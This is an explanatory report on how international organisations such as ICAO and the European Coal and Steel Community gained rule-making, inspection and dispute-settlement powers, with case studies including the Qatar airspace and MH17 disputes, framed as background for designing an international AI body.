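# Regulatory and dispute-settlement powers of international organisations, and what their designs imply for an AI body

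## What regulatory and dispute-settlement powers are, and how states grant them

An international organisation is a body that states set up, usually by treaty, with its own organs and staff. Most host negotiations, gather statistics and issue recommendations that members may ignore. A few can also adopt rules that bind their members, send inspectors into factories and reactors, license companies, or rule on disputes between governments. Governments rarely grant such powers, and understanding why they sometimes do has become more useful in practice since 2026, when several governments proposed an international body for artificial intelligence (AI).

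### Consent as the starting point

No world parliament makes international law. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it (formally confirm their acceptance). Custom can bind a state that never signed anything, but it grows out of what states do and accept as law. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) add in *The Concept of Legalization* that governments mostly interpret vague rules for themselves, and that no central legislature can overturn a self-serving reading.

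International courts also depend on states' consent. All 193 members of the United Nations (UN) belong to its highest court, the International Court of Justice, but the court can take up a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction. The Swiss foreign ministry's *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists three ways to do so. Two states can agree to bring a particular dispute. A state can join a treaty that sends disputes to the court. Or it can file a standing declaration that it accepts the court's jurisdiction.

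A state can declare that it accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which lets the court hear a case against it without its consent to that particular case. This works only among declaring states, each of which may sue the others and must appear if one of them sues it (International Court of Justice, *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory*, 2022). Iceland's declaration in February 2026 brought the total to 75 (Karsu, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*, 2026), well under half of the UN's members. A state can also narrow its declaration, as Canada did in 2023.

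States that have consented to a court's jurisdiction may still dispute how far that consent reaches. At the International Court of Justice, Nicaragua has accused Germany of facilitating genocide in Gaza by supporting Israel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*, Nicaragua relied on both countries' acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction and on a clause in the Genocide Convention that sends disputes to the court. Germany still told the judges in September 2026 that they had no jurisdiction, AFP reported in *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026). Where the respondent has given no consent at all, the court does not enter the case on its list, according to its handbook (2019).

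Jurisdiction also does not guarantee that states will obey a court. Russia has continued to attack Ukraine in violation of an order from the World Court, as WTOP News reported in *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary* (2026).

Organisations with stronger powers still rely on states' consent, but states give it earlier. A government accepts a procedure once, when it joins, and the procedure later produces rules, inspections or rulings that the government has not seen in advance and may dislike.

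### Four powers

Abbott and colleagues rank the rule-making powers of international bodies from weakest to strongest. At the weakest level, a body only provides a forum for negotiations. A body with more power drafts conventions that states may or may not adopt, and near the top of the ranking it issues regulations that bind members unless they withhold consent or opt out. The strongest power is to issue binding regulations and enforce them centrally, which hardly any international body can do.

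Verification means checking, through declarations, measurement or inspection, whether a state or company keeps a rule. It can be mild. The International Coffee Organization gathered reports from importing countries on what exporters had shipped, so an exporter could not simply understate its sales. The 1998 Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development leaves prosecution to national courts, while central inspectors check that each state polices its own firms. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001), the source of both examples, treats collecting information as the least intrusive task states can give a central body.

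Dispute-settlement powers can also be ranked from weak to strong. Mediators help the parties bargain, but the parties may leave the talks. Arbitrators issue a decision, which may or may not be binding. A court with compulsory jurisdiction can bind a government that did not want to appear before it. Abbott and colleagues rank highest the courts that private persons can approach directly and whose law national judges also apply.

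Enforcement, the power to impose consequences for a breach, is the rarest of the four. Koremenos and colleagues find that most organisations specify the possible punishments and leave members to carry them out at their own expense. The strongest penalty in a trade dispute is retaliation, in which the organisation authorises the injured member to withdraw benefits from the offender. The UN Security Council and the World Bank are exceptions. The Council imposed inspections, the destruction of weapons and the payment of compensation on Iraq, and the Bank can withhold money, though this works mainly on weak states that need its loans.

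### Delegation and pooling

A state can lose control of a decision through delegation or pooling, and the two call for different defences. Delegation means that states let an independent organ, such as a secretariat, inspectorate or court, act or decide for them, with the risk that its officials will pursue their own agenda. Pooling means that states decide jointly by a vote that can bind those who lose it, so each government risks being outvoted.

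*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) scored 72 organisations on delegation and pooling and found almost no correlation between the two. The International Maritime Organization, which sets safety and pollution rules for shipping, decides by majority in its assembly and council, but its 300 staff do little beyond secretarial work. The Andean Community, a group of South American countries, has nearly the opposite design. Its secretariat drafts legislation and can take a member state to the Andean Court, but the governments keep a veto over final decisions. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation scores zero on both. All its decisions need consensus, and its conventions bind only the members that later ratify them.

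A "strong organisation" can mean different things. One organisation may give its inspectors wide powers but let any one government block its board's decisions. Another may adopt decisions over some members' objections every year but have no staff able to check whether those members comply.

### Who a new rule binds

Whether an organisation can bind its members depends mostly on which of four procedures it uses. Under consensus, a decision passes only if no member present formally objects, so any member present can veto it. Under a qualified majority, a decision passes with a set share of the votes above half, often two-thirds. An opt-out makes a rule binding on every member except those that, by a deadline, reject it or give notice that their own practice differs. Ratification requires each state to accept the rule through its own constitutional process, which often means a vote in parliament.

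A hypothetical body of one hundred states regulates ferries and is considering a rule that every ferry carry a second emergency beacon. Seventy governments support the rule, ten do not care and abstain, and twenty oppose it because their shipowners would have to pay. Twelve of the opponents feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, while the other eight let the deadline pass. Only forty-five of the seventy supporters get the rule through their parliaments within five years.

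| Procedure | What happens | States bound |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | An opponent objects and the rule fails | 0 |
| Two-thirds vote, binding on all | Seventy votes clear the threshold of 67 | 100 |
| Two-thirds vote with an opt-out | The rule passes and twelve states object in time | 88 |
| Treaty, in force for each state that ratifies | Forty-five states ratify | 45 |
| Treaty, in force only once two-thirds ratify | Forty-five falls short of 67 | 0 |
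| Two-thirds vote on a recommendation | The text passes and obliges nobody | 0 |

Governments hold the same opinions about beacons in every row, and much of the gap between 45 and 88 comes from inertia. Silence counts as refusal under ratification, which loses twenty-five governments that wanted the rule, and as acceptance under the opt-out, which adds the ten indifferent states and the eight half-hearted opponents. Shipping went through much the same change. Hooghe and Marks recount that the maritime body's conventions needed ratification by two-thirds of its members, which became harder to achieve as membership grew beyond the original shipping nations. Since 1972 the organisation has routinely presumed that a member accepts a change unless it objects within a set time.

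The last row shows that a voting rule alone doesn't establish how much authority states have pooled. Hooghe and Marks judge pooling by its weakest element, so a majority vote counts for little if the result is only advisory or if every government must still ratify it. The UN General Assembly, for example, routinely votes by majority but has no formal power to legislate.

### Why a government would accept this

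Hooghe and Marks describe two episodes in the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, that show why a government might resist or accept majority voting. In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, brought the organisation to a standstill because he feared that majority voting would isolate France on farm policy, which transferred income to French farmers. Two decades later the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, commissioned a study of what the United Kingdom stood to lose from majority voting. Her officials concluded that the country had most to fear on social policy and the environment, but that it should still accept more majority voting because other governments' vetoes over market reform were the greater danger.

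Koremenos and colleagues develop this kind of reasoning into a general theory called rational design. They assume that states design institutions to serve their own goals. States that expect to keep dealing with one another can cooperate, because a state that cheats will lose future partners. But cooperation is fragile, for reasons that vary by subject: the parties may disagree over how to share the gains, each may be tempted to break the deal, there may be too many of them, or they may be unsure of what others are doing, what others want, or how the world works. Koremenos and colleagues offer sixteen conjectures linking these problems to features of institutional design.

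Several of the conjectures bear directly on the four powers. One is that each state will give up more individual control as the number of states grows, because every extra veto makes deadlock more likely and a state gains when the others lose their vetoes. Another is that states uncertain about each other's behaviour will collect information centrally, so that an honest mistake does not look like cheating. A third is that states will be more willing to let a third party judge, and perhaps enforce, where the temptation to cheat is strong. States can also move a subject to an organisation with better means of enforcement. The countries that produce most patents did this when they moved intellectual property to the World Trade Organization, though a specialised UN agency for it already existed.

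Uncertainty about future conditions pushes the other way. Cautious governments that cannot foresee how a rule will affect them should want vetoes, escape clauses and the chance to renegotiate. For its first thirty years, the Antarctic Treaty could be changed only by unanimous consent. After that, when its effects were better understood, a state could press for renegotiation under majority rule. The theory therefore gives conflicting advice to a large organisation dealing with a poorly understood problem, since size favours majority voting and uncertainty favours the veto. It offers no way to choose between them, because its conjectures take one cause at a time. Koremenos and colleagues also concede that many designs fail because states misread their situation or make mistakes.

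Abbott and colleagues instead examine what states have committed themselves to. They describe "legalization" along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a commitment is legally binding. Precision is how clearly the rule specifies the conduct it requires. Delegation is the authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. Hooghe and Marks use "delegation" more narrowly, scoring secretariats but not courts. Governments can combine the three dimensions as they like. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority to third parties. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East–West accord on security and cooperation, is moderately precise and explicitly not binding.

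Precise rules and delegation can substitute for each other. When drafters cannot foresee the cases that will arise, they may write a broad standard and leave a court or agency to fill it in, as the founders of the European Community did for much of competition law. A government that distrusts the court will want precise rules instead. At the 1998 conference on the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide, the United States asked for exact definitions of each offence to limit the judges' discretion. Abbott and colleagues observe that willingness to delegate often depends on how well the rules seem able to restrain the court or agency.

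Their definition deliberately leaves out whether states comply. A treaty can rank high on all three dimensions and still go unobserved.

### The realist objection

Realists, who hold that power decides most of what happens between states, think these accounts give international institutions too much credit. They see the institutions as little more than instruments of strong states, which sign rules they would have followed anyway and ignore or leave those that start to harm their interests. Koremenos and colleagues answer that governments would have little reason to fight so hard over design if it made no difference, and that institutions outlast the balance of power that produced them. Germany and Japan, for example, still lack permanent seats on the Security Council because of a decision made in 1944–45.

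That reply establishes that institutions matter somewhat, but not that they change what strong states do. Scholars who share the rational-choice approach have raised a sharper version of this doubt. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) responded to researchers who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that help and persuasion work better than punishment. They compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that the under-rehearsed orchestras chose easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect members to break.

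On this view, the important feature of a treaty is its depth, the distance between what it requires and what its members would have done without it. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. Cheating on a small cut gains a country little, so the threat of two periods of renewed high tariffs is enough to sustain a 5 percent reduction. As cuts deepen, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Even the threat of ending cooperation permanently sustains a reduction of only about 37 percent.

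The argument shows that high compliance rates are not evidence that an organisation has power. It does not show that shallow treaties are worthless, because the phrase "would have done anyway" is ambiguous. A country may be willing to cut its tariffs if others do the same, but not alone. A rule that suits such a country still changes its conduct, because the rule, with some means of checking it, makes the others' cuts believable. A harder test is a decision that goes against a strong member on something it cares about. The member's response, and what the other members can do about it, are better evidence of the organisation's power than years of routine compliance.

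### Eight bodies that received such powers

Eight cases allow that test across a range of powers. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for flight. The European communities for coal, steel and nuclear fuel dealt directly with companies. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons send inspectors. Parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can tighten some of its controls by vote. The International Seabed Authority licenses mining. The World Health Organization has health regulations that states can opt out of. The World Trade Organization built a dispute system in which a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to block it. The eight have also fared differently. For example, the coal and steel treaty expired in 2002, and the World Trade Organization's appeals court stopped working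 in 2019.

The eight cases are a skewed sample because they include only organisations that exist or once existed. Governments also consider such powers and refuse them, and refusals leave fewer records than organisations do. The negotiators of the Law of the Sea Treaty, for example, decided against stronger central institutions after a sharp dispute. Research is skewed in a similar way. Hooghe and Marks note that the most studied bodies are unusual. Of the 72 in their study, the European Union has the most delegation, and the World Bank and International Monetary Fund have the most pooling. The eight cases include no body like the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation, which has neither delegation nor pooling. Anyone judging from these cases alone would overestimate the chances of a new grant of powers.

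## Civil aviation: the International Civil Aviation Organization

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal with 193 member states, writes the technical rules for international flight and can rule on disputes between its members. Both powers belong to its Council, whose members represent governments. States use the rule-making power constantly but have rarely used the power to settle disputes, and ICAO first decided the merits of a dispute only in 2025.

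### What governments agreed in Chicago

By 1944 the Second World War had produced long-range transport aircraft, trained crews and airfields around the world, and governments expected airlines to take them over after the war. The United States called a conference in Chicago, and more than fifty states sent delegates. On 7 December they signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation, or Chicago Convention. Its preamble, reprinted in ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), states that aviation could build friendship between nations but that its abuse could become "a threat to the general security".

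The delegates had good reason to agree on technical rules. An aircraft may cross several countries in a day, and its crew cannot learn new radio procedures, runway markings and licence requirements for each one. A government gains little by departing from the common rules, because doing so mostly makes trouble for its own airlines.

Routes were harder to agree on, because they decided which countries' airlines would earn the money. The United States, with by far the largest fleet of transport aircraft, wanted its airlines free to fly wherever they could find passengers. Britain wanted an international authority to share out flights and control fares. Australia and New Zealand proposed international ownership of the main routes. The conference could not settle the argument. The Convention confirms each state's sovereignty over its own airspace, and Article 6 requires scheduled international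 airlines to get permission from every state they serve. Governments have since traded routes mainly in bilateral treaties, many modelled on the one Britain and the United States signed in Bermuda in 1946.

ICAO therefore received its rule-making power over a subject from which the delegates had removed the most valuable question.

### How a standard comes to bind

ICAO's standards are set out in annexes to the Convention, of which there were nineteen by 2013, covering subjects such as pilots' licences, airworthiness, air traffic control and security. The Air Navigation Commission, a technical body, works on most drafts and recommends them to the Council, which the Assembly of all members elects every three years.

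Under Article 90, the Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote and sends it to every member state. The standard takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council decides, unless a majority of states register their disapproval in the meantime. When the Council had 36 seats, 24 governments could therefore adopt a standard for all 193 member states, and 97 states would have had to register disapproval to stop it.

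Article 38 gives individual states an easier way to opt out of a standard. A state that finds a standard impracticable, or thinks a different practice necessary, can depart from it without anyone's approval. It must notify ICAO of the difference, and after an amendment it has 60 days from adoption to do so. The Council passes the notice on to the other members, so a pilot bound for that country can learn in advance where its practice departs from the standard. States cannot opt out over the high seas, where Article 12 applies ICAO's rules directly.

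Amending the Convention is much slower than adopting a standard, because an amendment needs ratification. A new standard for equipment in every airliner's cockpit can take effect within months. In October 2016 ICAO's members approved two amendments, one to enlarge the Council from 36 seats to 40 and the other to enlarge the Air Navigation Commission from 19 to 21. Each needed 128 ratifications, and Ecuador supplied the last one on 12 June 2026, according to EFE's *La OACI amplía la representación en sus órganos de gobierno* (2026). The four extra Council seats took almost ten years, although hardly anyone opposed them.

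The weak point in the standards procedure is the duty to notify. A government that falls short of a standard because it lacks inspectors may not know it, or may prefer not to disclose it. The Convention sets no penalty for failing to notify and gives ICAO no right to inspect.

### What gives the standards force

The pressure to comply comes mostly from Article 33. The state where an aircraft is registered certifies that the aircraft is airworthy and its crew competent. Other states must recognise those certificates if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. If the requirements fall short, other states may turn the aircraft away, so no central authority has to punish the state that issued the certificates. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed a similar arrangement for AI.

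States need to know which countries fall below ICAO's minimum standards. The United States began assessing foreign aviation regulators itself in 1992. ICAO followed with voluntary audits, which its Assembly made compulsory in 1999 without amending the Chicago Convention. The auditors examine national regulators, which remain responsible for overseeing individual airlines. They check whether the country has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors, and a working system for licensing airlines and following up on faults. If a regulator allows a serious risk to continue, ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern", which the industry calls a red flag.

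Thai airlines lost business as a result of an ICAO audit. In early 2015 ICAO's auditors found that the Thai regulator had too few qualified staff and had licensed airlines without adequate checks. Within weeks, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO published a red flag in June. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration moved Thailand to its lower safety category, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States and from selling seats on their flights under an American partner's flight code. Thailand set up a new regulator and recertified its international airlines. ICAO lifted the red flag in October 2017, but the American downgrade lasted until April 2025.

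In this case, governments imposed the penalties to protect their own passengers, relying on ICAO's finding. ICAO has little control over such penalties. It was satisfied in 2017, but the United States made its own assessment and kept its restriction until 2025, more than seven years later.

Losing access to a market hurts a country only if it wants that access. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russian airlines kept flying aircraft leased from foreign owners. The European Union considered that these aircraft lacked valid certificates of airworthiness, and that April it put 21 of the airlines on its list of banned carriers. It had already closed its airspace to them because of the invasion of Ukraine, so the ban had little effect on them. Interfax-Ukraine's *РФ відмовилася від балотування до Ради ІСАО* reported that in late 2026 Ukraine's government was still accusing Russia of operating aircraft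 without valid certificates.

### A council that decides disputes

The Convention's chapter on disputes, which ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* reproduces, gives the Council compulsory jurisdiction. If two or more states disagree about the Convention or its annexes and cannot settle the matter by negotiation, any state concerned can bring it to the Council (Article 84). Council members that are parties to the dispute may not vote on it. Either side can appeal within sixty days to an arbitral tribunal, if the parties agree on one, or otherwise to the International Court of Justice (ICJ).

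The Convention treats airlines much more harshly than governments. If the Council decides that an airline is breaking the Convention, its decision normally stays in force during an appeal. Once the decision is final, every member must close its airspace to the airline if it still does not conform. On any other matter, an appeal suspends the Council's decision until the court or tribunal has ruled (Article 86). A state found in default loses its vote in the Assembly and the Council.

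For seventy years the Council avoided ruling on the merits of any dispute. In 1952 India complained that Pakistan would not let its aircraft cross Pakistani territory on the way to Afghanistan, and the two countries settled. Britain's 1967 complaint about Spanish restrictions near Gibraltar lapsed without a ruling. In 1971 India closed its airspace to Pakistani aircraft after a hijacking, which cut the direct route between the two halves of Pakistan. Pakistan complained, and India argued that the Council had no jurisdiction. The Council rejected that argument, and India appealed to the ICJ. The ICJ ruled in 1972 that states could appeal against decisions on jurisdiction as well as final ones, and that the Council did have jurisdiction. India and Pakistan later settled. A US complaint in 2000 about European noise rules for older aircraft also ended in a settlement.

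The UNSW commentary *Does the UN aviation body have the power to punish Russia* (2022) repeats an older description of the Council as less a court of law than "a facilitator for settlement". The early record fits that description, but the description leaves open what the Council can do when one side does not want to settle.

### The Qatar airspace case

On 5 June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates broke off relations with Qatar. They barred Qatari aircraft from their airports and airspace, and required other airlines flying to or from Qatar to get prior approval. The four accused Qatar of breaking its 2013 and 2014 agreements not to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. Qatar challenged the airspace restrictions before the Council that October.

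The four governments answered that the Council had no jurisdiction. They argued that the real dispute was about terrorism and interference, and that their restrictions were lawful countermeasures, which are normally illegal steps that a state may take in response to another state's breach. They also argued that Qatar had not tried to negotiate first. In June 2018 the Council rejected these objections by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, and gave no reasons.

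The four states appealed to the ICJ and lost. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 14 July 2020* (2020), the judges held that a disagreement about the Convention remains one even when it is part of a larger conflict. They also held that a state cannot remove the Council's jurisdiction through its choice of defence. Otherwise any government could escape a case by calling its conduct a countermeasure. The court required a genuine attempt at negotiation that had ended in futility or deadlock, and found that Qatar's appeals to ICAO itself in the summer of 2017 met this requirement.

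The four governments had also complained that the Council did not deliberate, voted by secret ballot, gave them together only as much speaking time as Qatar alone, and gave no reasons for its decision, although its own rules require them (Rose 2021, *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council*). The judges answered in one sentence that none of this had prejudiced "in any fundamental way the requirements of a just procedure". They added that they could review future decisions better if the Council gave its reasons. Rose thinks the Council may still not do so, since it has a history of leaving reasons out and most of its members are not lawyers.

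The case never reached a ruling on whether the restrictions were legal. The four governments reopened their airspace in January 2021 as part of a political settlement, three and a half years after closing it.

### The ruling on Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died. A Dutch-led criminal investigation concluded that the missile came from a Buk launcher brought in from Russia, which Russia denies.

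Article 3 *bis* of the Convention, which covers such cases, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's members adopted it in 1984, a year after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner. Australia and the Netherlands held Russia responsible in 2018 and began talks, but Russia ended them. In March 2022 the two countries took the dispute to the Council, the Dutch government announced in *The Netherlands and Australia submit complaint against Russia* (2022). Russia took part in the proceedings until it withdrew in June 2024, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency.

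On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law". ICAO said this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between member states. In its written decision of 30 June, the Council ordered the three governments to negotiate in good faith over full reparation, according to the EU's *Ukraine* statement of July 2026. Australia and the Netherlands asked Russia twice in August to start talks and received no answer. On 18 September Russia appealed to the ICJ, and under Article 86 the appeal suspended the order.

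After eleven years, the strongest remedy the two governments had obtained was an order to hold talks, which Russia could suspend by filing an appeal. They also have a formal finding that Russia broke the Convention, but Russia wants the court to declare that finding void.

One of Russia's main grounds is Article 89, which preserves the "freedom of action" of states affected by war. Russia argues that the Convention therefore does not cover military action in an armed conflict, and that the Council had no jurisdiction. The Council, reading Article 89 together with Article 3 *bis*, had concluded that a state does not violate Article 3 *bis* if its use of force complies with the UN Charter or its military operations comply with the laws of war. On that reading, war excuses only conduct that other rules of international law permit.

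In *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?*, Pezzano (2026) argues for a third reading, under which a state that starts an illegal war cannot use that war to suspend its own treaty obligations, because it would then benefit from its aggression. Pezzano concedes that this reading would be hard to apply to MH17. The UN General Assembly condemned the 2022 invasion as aggression, but no comparable finding exists for the fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

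Russia also disputes the facts, and has given two accounts that cannot both be true, though litigants may plead alternatives. Its application suggested that separatists had captured the launcher from the Ukrainian army, according to JURIST's *Russia files appeal against UN Aviation Council MH17 decision*. In July 2026 its foreign ministry spoke of evidence that Ukrainian forces had shot the aircraft down, TASS reported.

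### Whether government representatives can judge

Russia filed its main written argument with the ICJ on 29 June 2026. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said when presenting it that Council members "aren't independent justices or arbitrators" but representatives of states, and that they had ruled without properly studying the evidence. The ministry argued that the Council had merely endorsed an investigation by governments hostile to Russia.

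The ICJ held in 2020 that the power to settle disputes does not make ICAO's Council "a judicial institution in the proper sense of that term", because its members are government representatives and not independent individuals. Two judges went further. Kirill Gevorgian pointed out that members act on instructions from their governments. Franklin Berman rejected every ground of appeal raised by the four governments in the Gulf case, but still doubted that the drafters of the 1944 Convention had meant to create a judicial power at all. He suggested that the Council might instead give authoritative rulings on what the Convention means for everyone, without passing judgment on particular states.

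Australia and the Netherlands rely on the Convention's text. The Dutch government's *ICAO Council* states that the Council decides whether countries have violated the Convention. Russia accepted that arrangement when it joined, and the Convention lets countries appeal a biased or mistaken decision to independent judges, as Russia is now doing. Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, called the appeal "deplorable" and promised to resist it strongly, according to Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal*.

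The Netherlands and Australia have the stronger argument on jurisdiction. If the Council's composition disqualified it, Article 84 would be useless, and the International Court of Justice has twice upheld the Council's jurisdiction. Russia's complaint about the evidence is hard to reconcile with its decision to withdraw from the proceedings a year before the vote. In July 2025 an independent court, the European Court of Human Rights, reached the same conclusion as the Council on responsibility, unanimously holding Russia responsible for the downing.

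Russia may still be able to challenge the ruling on procedural grounds. In 1972 and 2020 the ICJ could excuse the Council's loose methods because the appeals raised purely legal questions, which the judges could answer afresh. The MH17 case, however, depends on who fired a missile, where the launcher came from and whether the act counts as Russia's. The American Society of International Law notes that the court has never before reviewed a Council decision about the use of force against a civil aircraft. If the judges defer to the Council's findings, the way a body of government representatives reached them will matter a good deal. If they re-examine the evidence themselves, the Council's ruling will have served mainly to bring the case before the court.

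A second pending appeal includes an account of those methods, though only from the losing side. In January 2020 Iran's military shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 by mistake, killing all 176 people on board. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought the case to the Council in 2024. Iran objected that the four states had not genuinely negotiated and that the United Kingdom had not shown that any of its nationals were on the flight. According to Iran's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2025), the Council gave each party 30 minutes to speak and 5 to reply, then asked no questions, held no deliberation, and rejected both objections in a single secret ballot by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions.

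This time the Council did give reasons, as the court had asked in 2020, but Iran reproduces two versions of them. In the text that members voted on, the United Kingdom could bring its claim simply as a state concerned in the disagreement. In the text that Iran received three and a half weeks later, the United Kingdom could do so because the case "specially affected" that country. If Iran's account is right, members voted for one legal argument and the Council issued another. A court of independent judges would struggle to defend doing that, even if the result was correct.

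### Reform, and a larger Council

ICAO's members know about the problem. A working paper (ICAO, 2022) sought the Assembly's support for a group of legal experts reviewing the rules for disputes. Bolder proposals would send disputes to arbitrators inside or outside ICAO. Advocates point to other treaty systems as models, such as the World Trade Organization, where independent experts judge disputes. Leloudas, who surveyed the proposals for an ICAO meeting, finds that most would need money from member states and an amendment to the Convention. At least two-thirds of the members would have to ratify an amendment, and the states most likely to face a complaint could decline to do so.

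The amendment that did succeed left the Council's two roles unchanged. On 20 November 2026 an extraordinary session of the Assembly filled the four new seats. Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*. Adopting a standard now takes 27 votes out of 40.

Russia, which lost its Council seat in 2022, did not stand for election. Ukraine's government attributed this to pressure from Ukraine, the United States and European countries, Interfax-Ukraine reported. Ukraine is one of the four states suing Iran before the Council. Lobbying over seats is ordinary diplomacy in a body that writes technical standards, but Council members also vote on whether states have broken the law.

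Russia's absence from the Council also weakens the only penalty that the Convention provides for a government in default. Russia could lose only its vote in the Assembly, and only if the ICJ upheld the decision and Russia still refused to comply. The case is in written pleadings, and the next step before any hearing is the Australian and Dutch reply to Russia's June filing.

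## Coal, steel and nuclear fuel in Europe: power over companies

The International Civil Aviation Organization deals with governments, and its decisions mostly reach airlines through national regulators. In the 1950s, six Western European states set up authorities that could give orders directly to companies. The European Coal and Steel Community taxed mines and steelworks and could fine them. The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, still sends inspectors into private nuclear plants, and in 1990 it placed a German fuel maker under outside administration.

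### Why six governments agreed

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority that other countries could join. Jean Monnet, who ran France's economic planning office, had drafted the plan. Armies needed coal and steel, and Schuman said that pooling them would make another war between the two countries materially impossible. France also had a commercial worry, because its steelworks depended on coke from the Ruhr, West Germany's main mining district, and German industry was recovering fast.

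West Germany had less to lose than governments usually do when they delegate powers, because the Allies had already taken most of what it would give up. In 1948 the British and American occupation authorities ordered the break-up of the large coal and steel groups, and in 1949 the Western Allies set up an International Authority for the Ruhr to supervise the district's production. Schuman's plan let Chancellor Konrad Adenauer exchange foreign control for an authority in which Germany would be an equal member.

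The United States backed the plan because it wanted German industry to help defend Western Europe without alarming France. When arguments over the break-up of the Ruhr groups delayed the treaty, the American High Commissioner in Germany, John McCloy, pressed the industrialists to settle. In 1954 the US government lent the new authority $100 million.

France asked every government to accept the principle of a binding authority before negotiations began. Britain refused and stayed out. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Paris on 18 April 1951, for a term of fifty years. Coal and steel suited a central authority because a fairly small number of large firms made standard products that officials could count in tonnes.

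### What the High Authority could do to a company

The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had nine members who could not take instructions from any government. Under the *Treaty constituting the European Coal and Steel Community* (CVCE, 1951), it could issue decisions that were binding in every detail, recommendations that were binding only in their aims, and non-binding opinions. It began work in Luxembourg on 10 August 1952, and an early Community report described its decisions as directly binding, like those of national governments. A mine owner in the Ruhr or Lorraine had to obey them without waiting for a national law.

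The High Authority also had its own income, from a levy that each company paid on the value of the coal and steel it produced. The High Authority could set the rate at up to 1 percent without asking the governments, but a higher rate needed a two-thirds vote of their ministers. Most international organisations depend on contributions that a dissatisfied member can pay late or withhold. The levy removed that threat and gave lenders some assurance when the High Authority borrowed to finance investment in the two industries.

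Companies had to give the High Authority information on request. University of Rome Tor Vergata's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community, ECSC Treaty* gives the penalties for refusing as a fine of up to 1 percent of annual turnover, plus up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day's delay. A steelmaker with annual sales of 365 million francs could therefore owe up to 3.65 million francs, plus up to 50,000 for each day's delay. National authorities had to enforce these fines as they would a domestic judgment, without reopening the merits, so the High Authority did not need to sue to collect.

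In return, companies could challenge the High Authority before a Court of Justice, whereas only states can bring cases to the International Court of Justice. A firm could contest any decision addressed to it, but it could contest a general decision only by arguing that the High Authority had misused its powers against that firm. The Italian steelmaker Meroni won an important case in 1958 over a fund that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise scrap metal. The High Authority had let private bodies in Brussels run the fund, and the Court ruled that it could not give such wide discretion to bodies outside the treaty's safeguards.

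Governments kept one strong check on the High Authority, a Council of Ministers representing the six states. Dutch negotiators had insisted on the Council because they feared that the larger countries might dominate the Authority. The Authority needed the Council's assent for its most intrusive measures, including limits on how much each company could produce.

### The coal crisis of 1958–59

In 1958 industry slowed, oil and American coal became cheaper, and unsold European coal piled up at the mines. Article 58 of the treaty allowed the High Authority to respond to such a slump by declaring a "manifest crisis" and setting a production quota for every company, with fines for exceeding it. This required the agreement of the Council, by a majority of the six governments that included at least one of the two largest producers, France and West Germany. Those two could therefore block quotas together,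 but neither could do so alone.

The High Authority first urged governments to cut production voluntarily, with little effect. In the spring of 1959 it asked for compulsory quotas and limits on imports. Time's *Western Europe Old Habits* reported that the German economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, preferred tariffs on outside coal and higher taxes on other fuels, while Italy and Luxembourg wanted to go on buying cheap American coal. It also reported that the French said cutting their output to help Belgium would mean "exporting unemployment into France", and hinted that they might disobey.

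On 14 May 1959 the Council refused the High Authority's request, according to CVCE (1997), a research centre on European integration. The French minister who chaired the meeting, Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, denied that the Council was taking back the High Authority's powers. According to a press report of the time, also held by CVCE, he said the Council had only declined to authorise new powers for a plan that most ministers thought too *dirigiste* (involving too much state direction). He also said most of them expected the market to improve soon. The market did not improve, and coal mining in the six countries shrank for decades.

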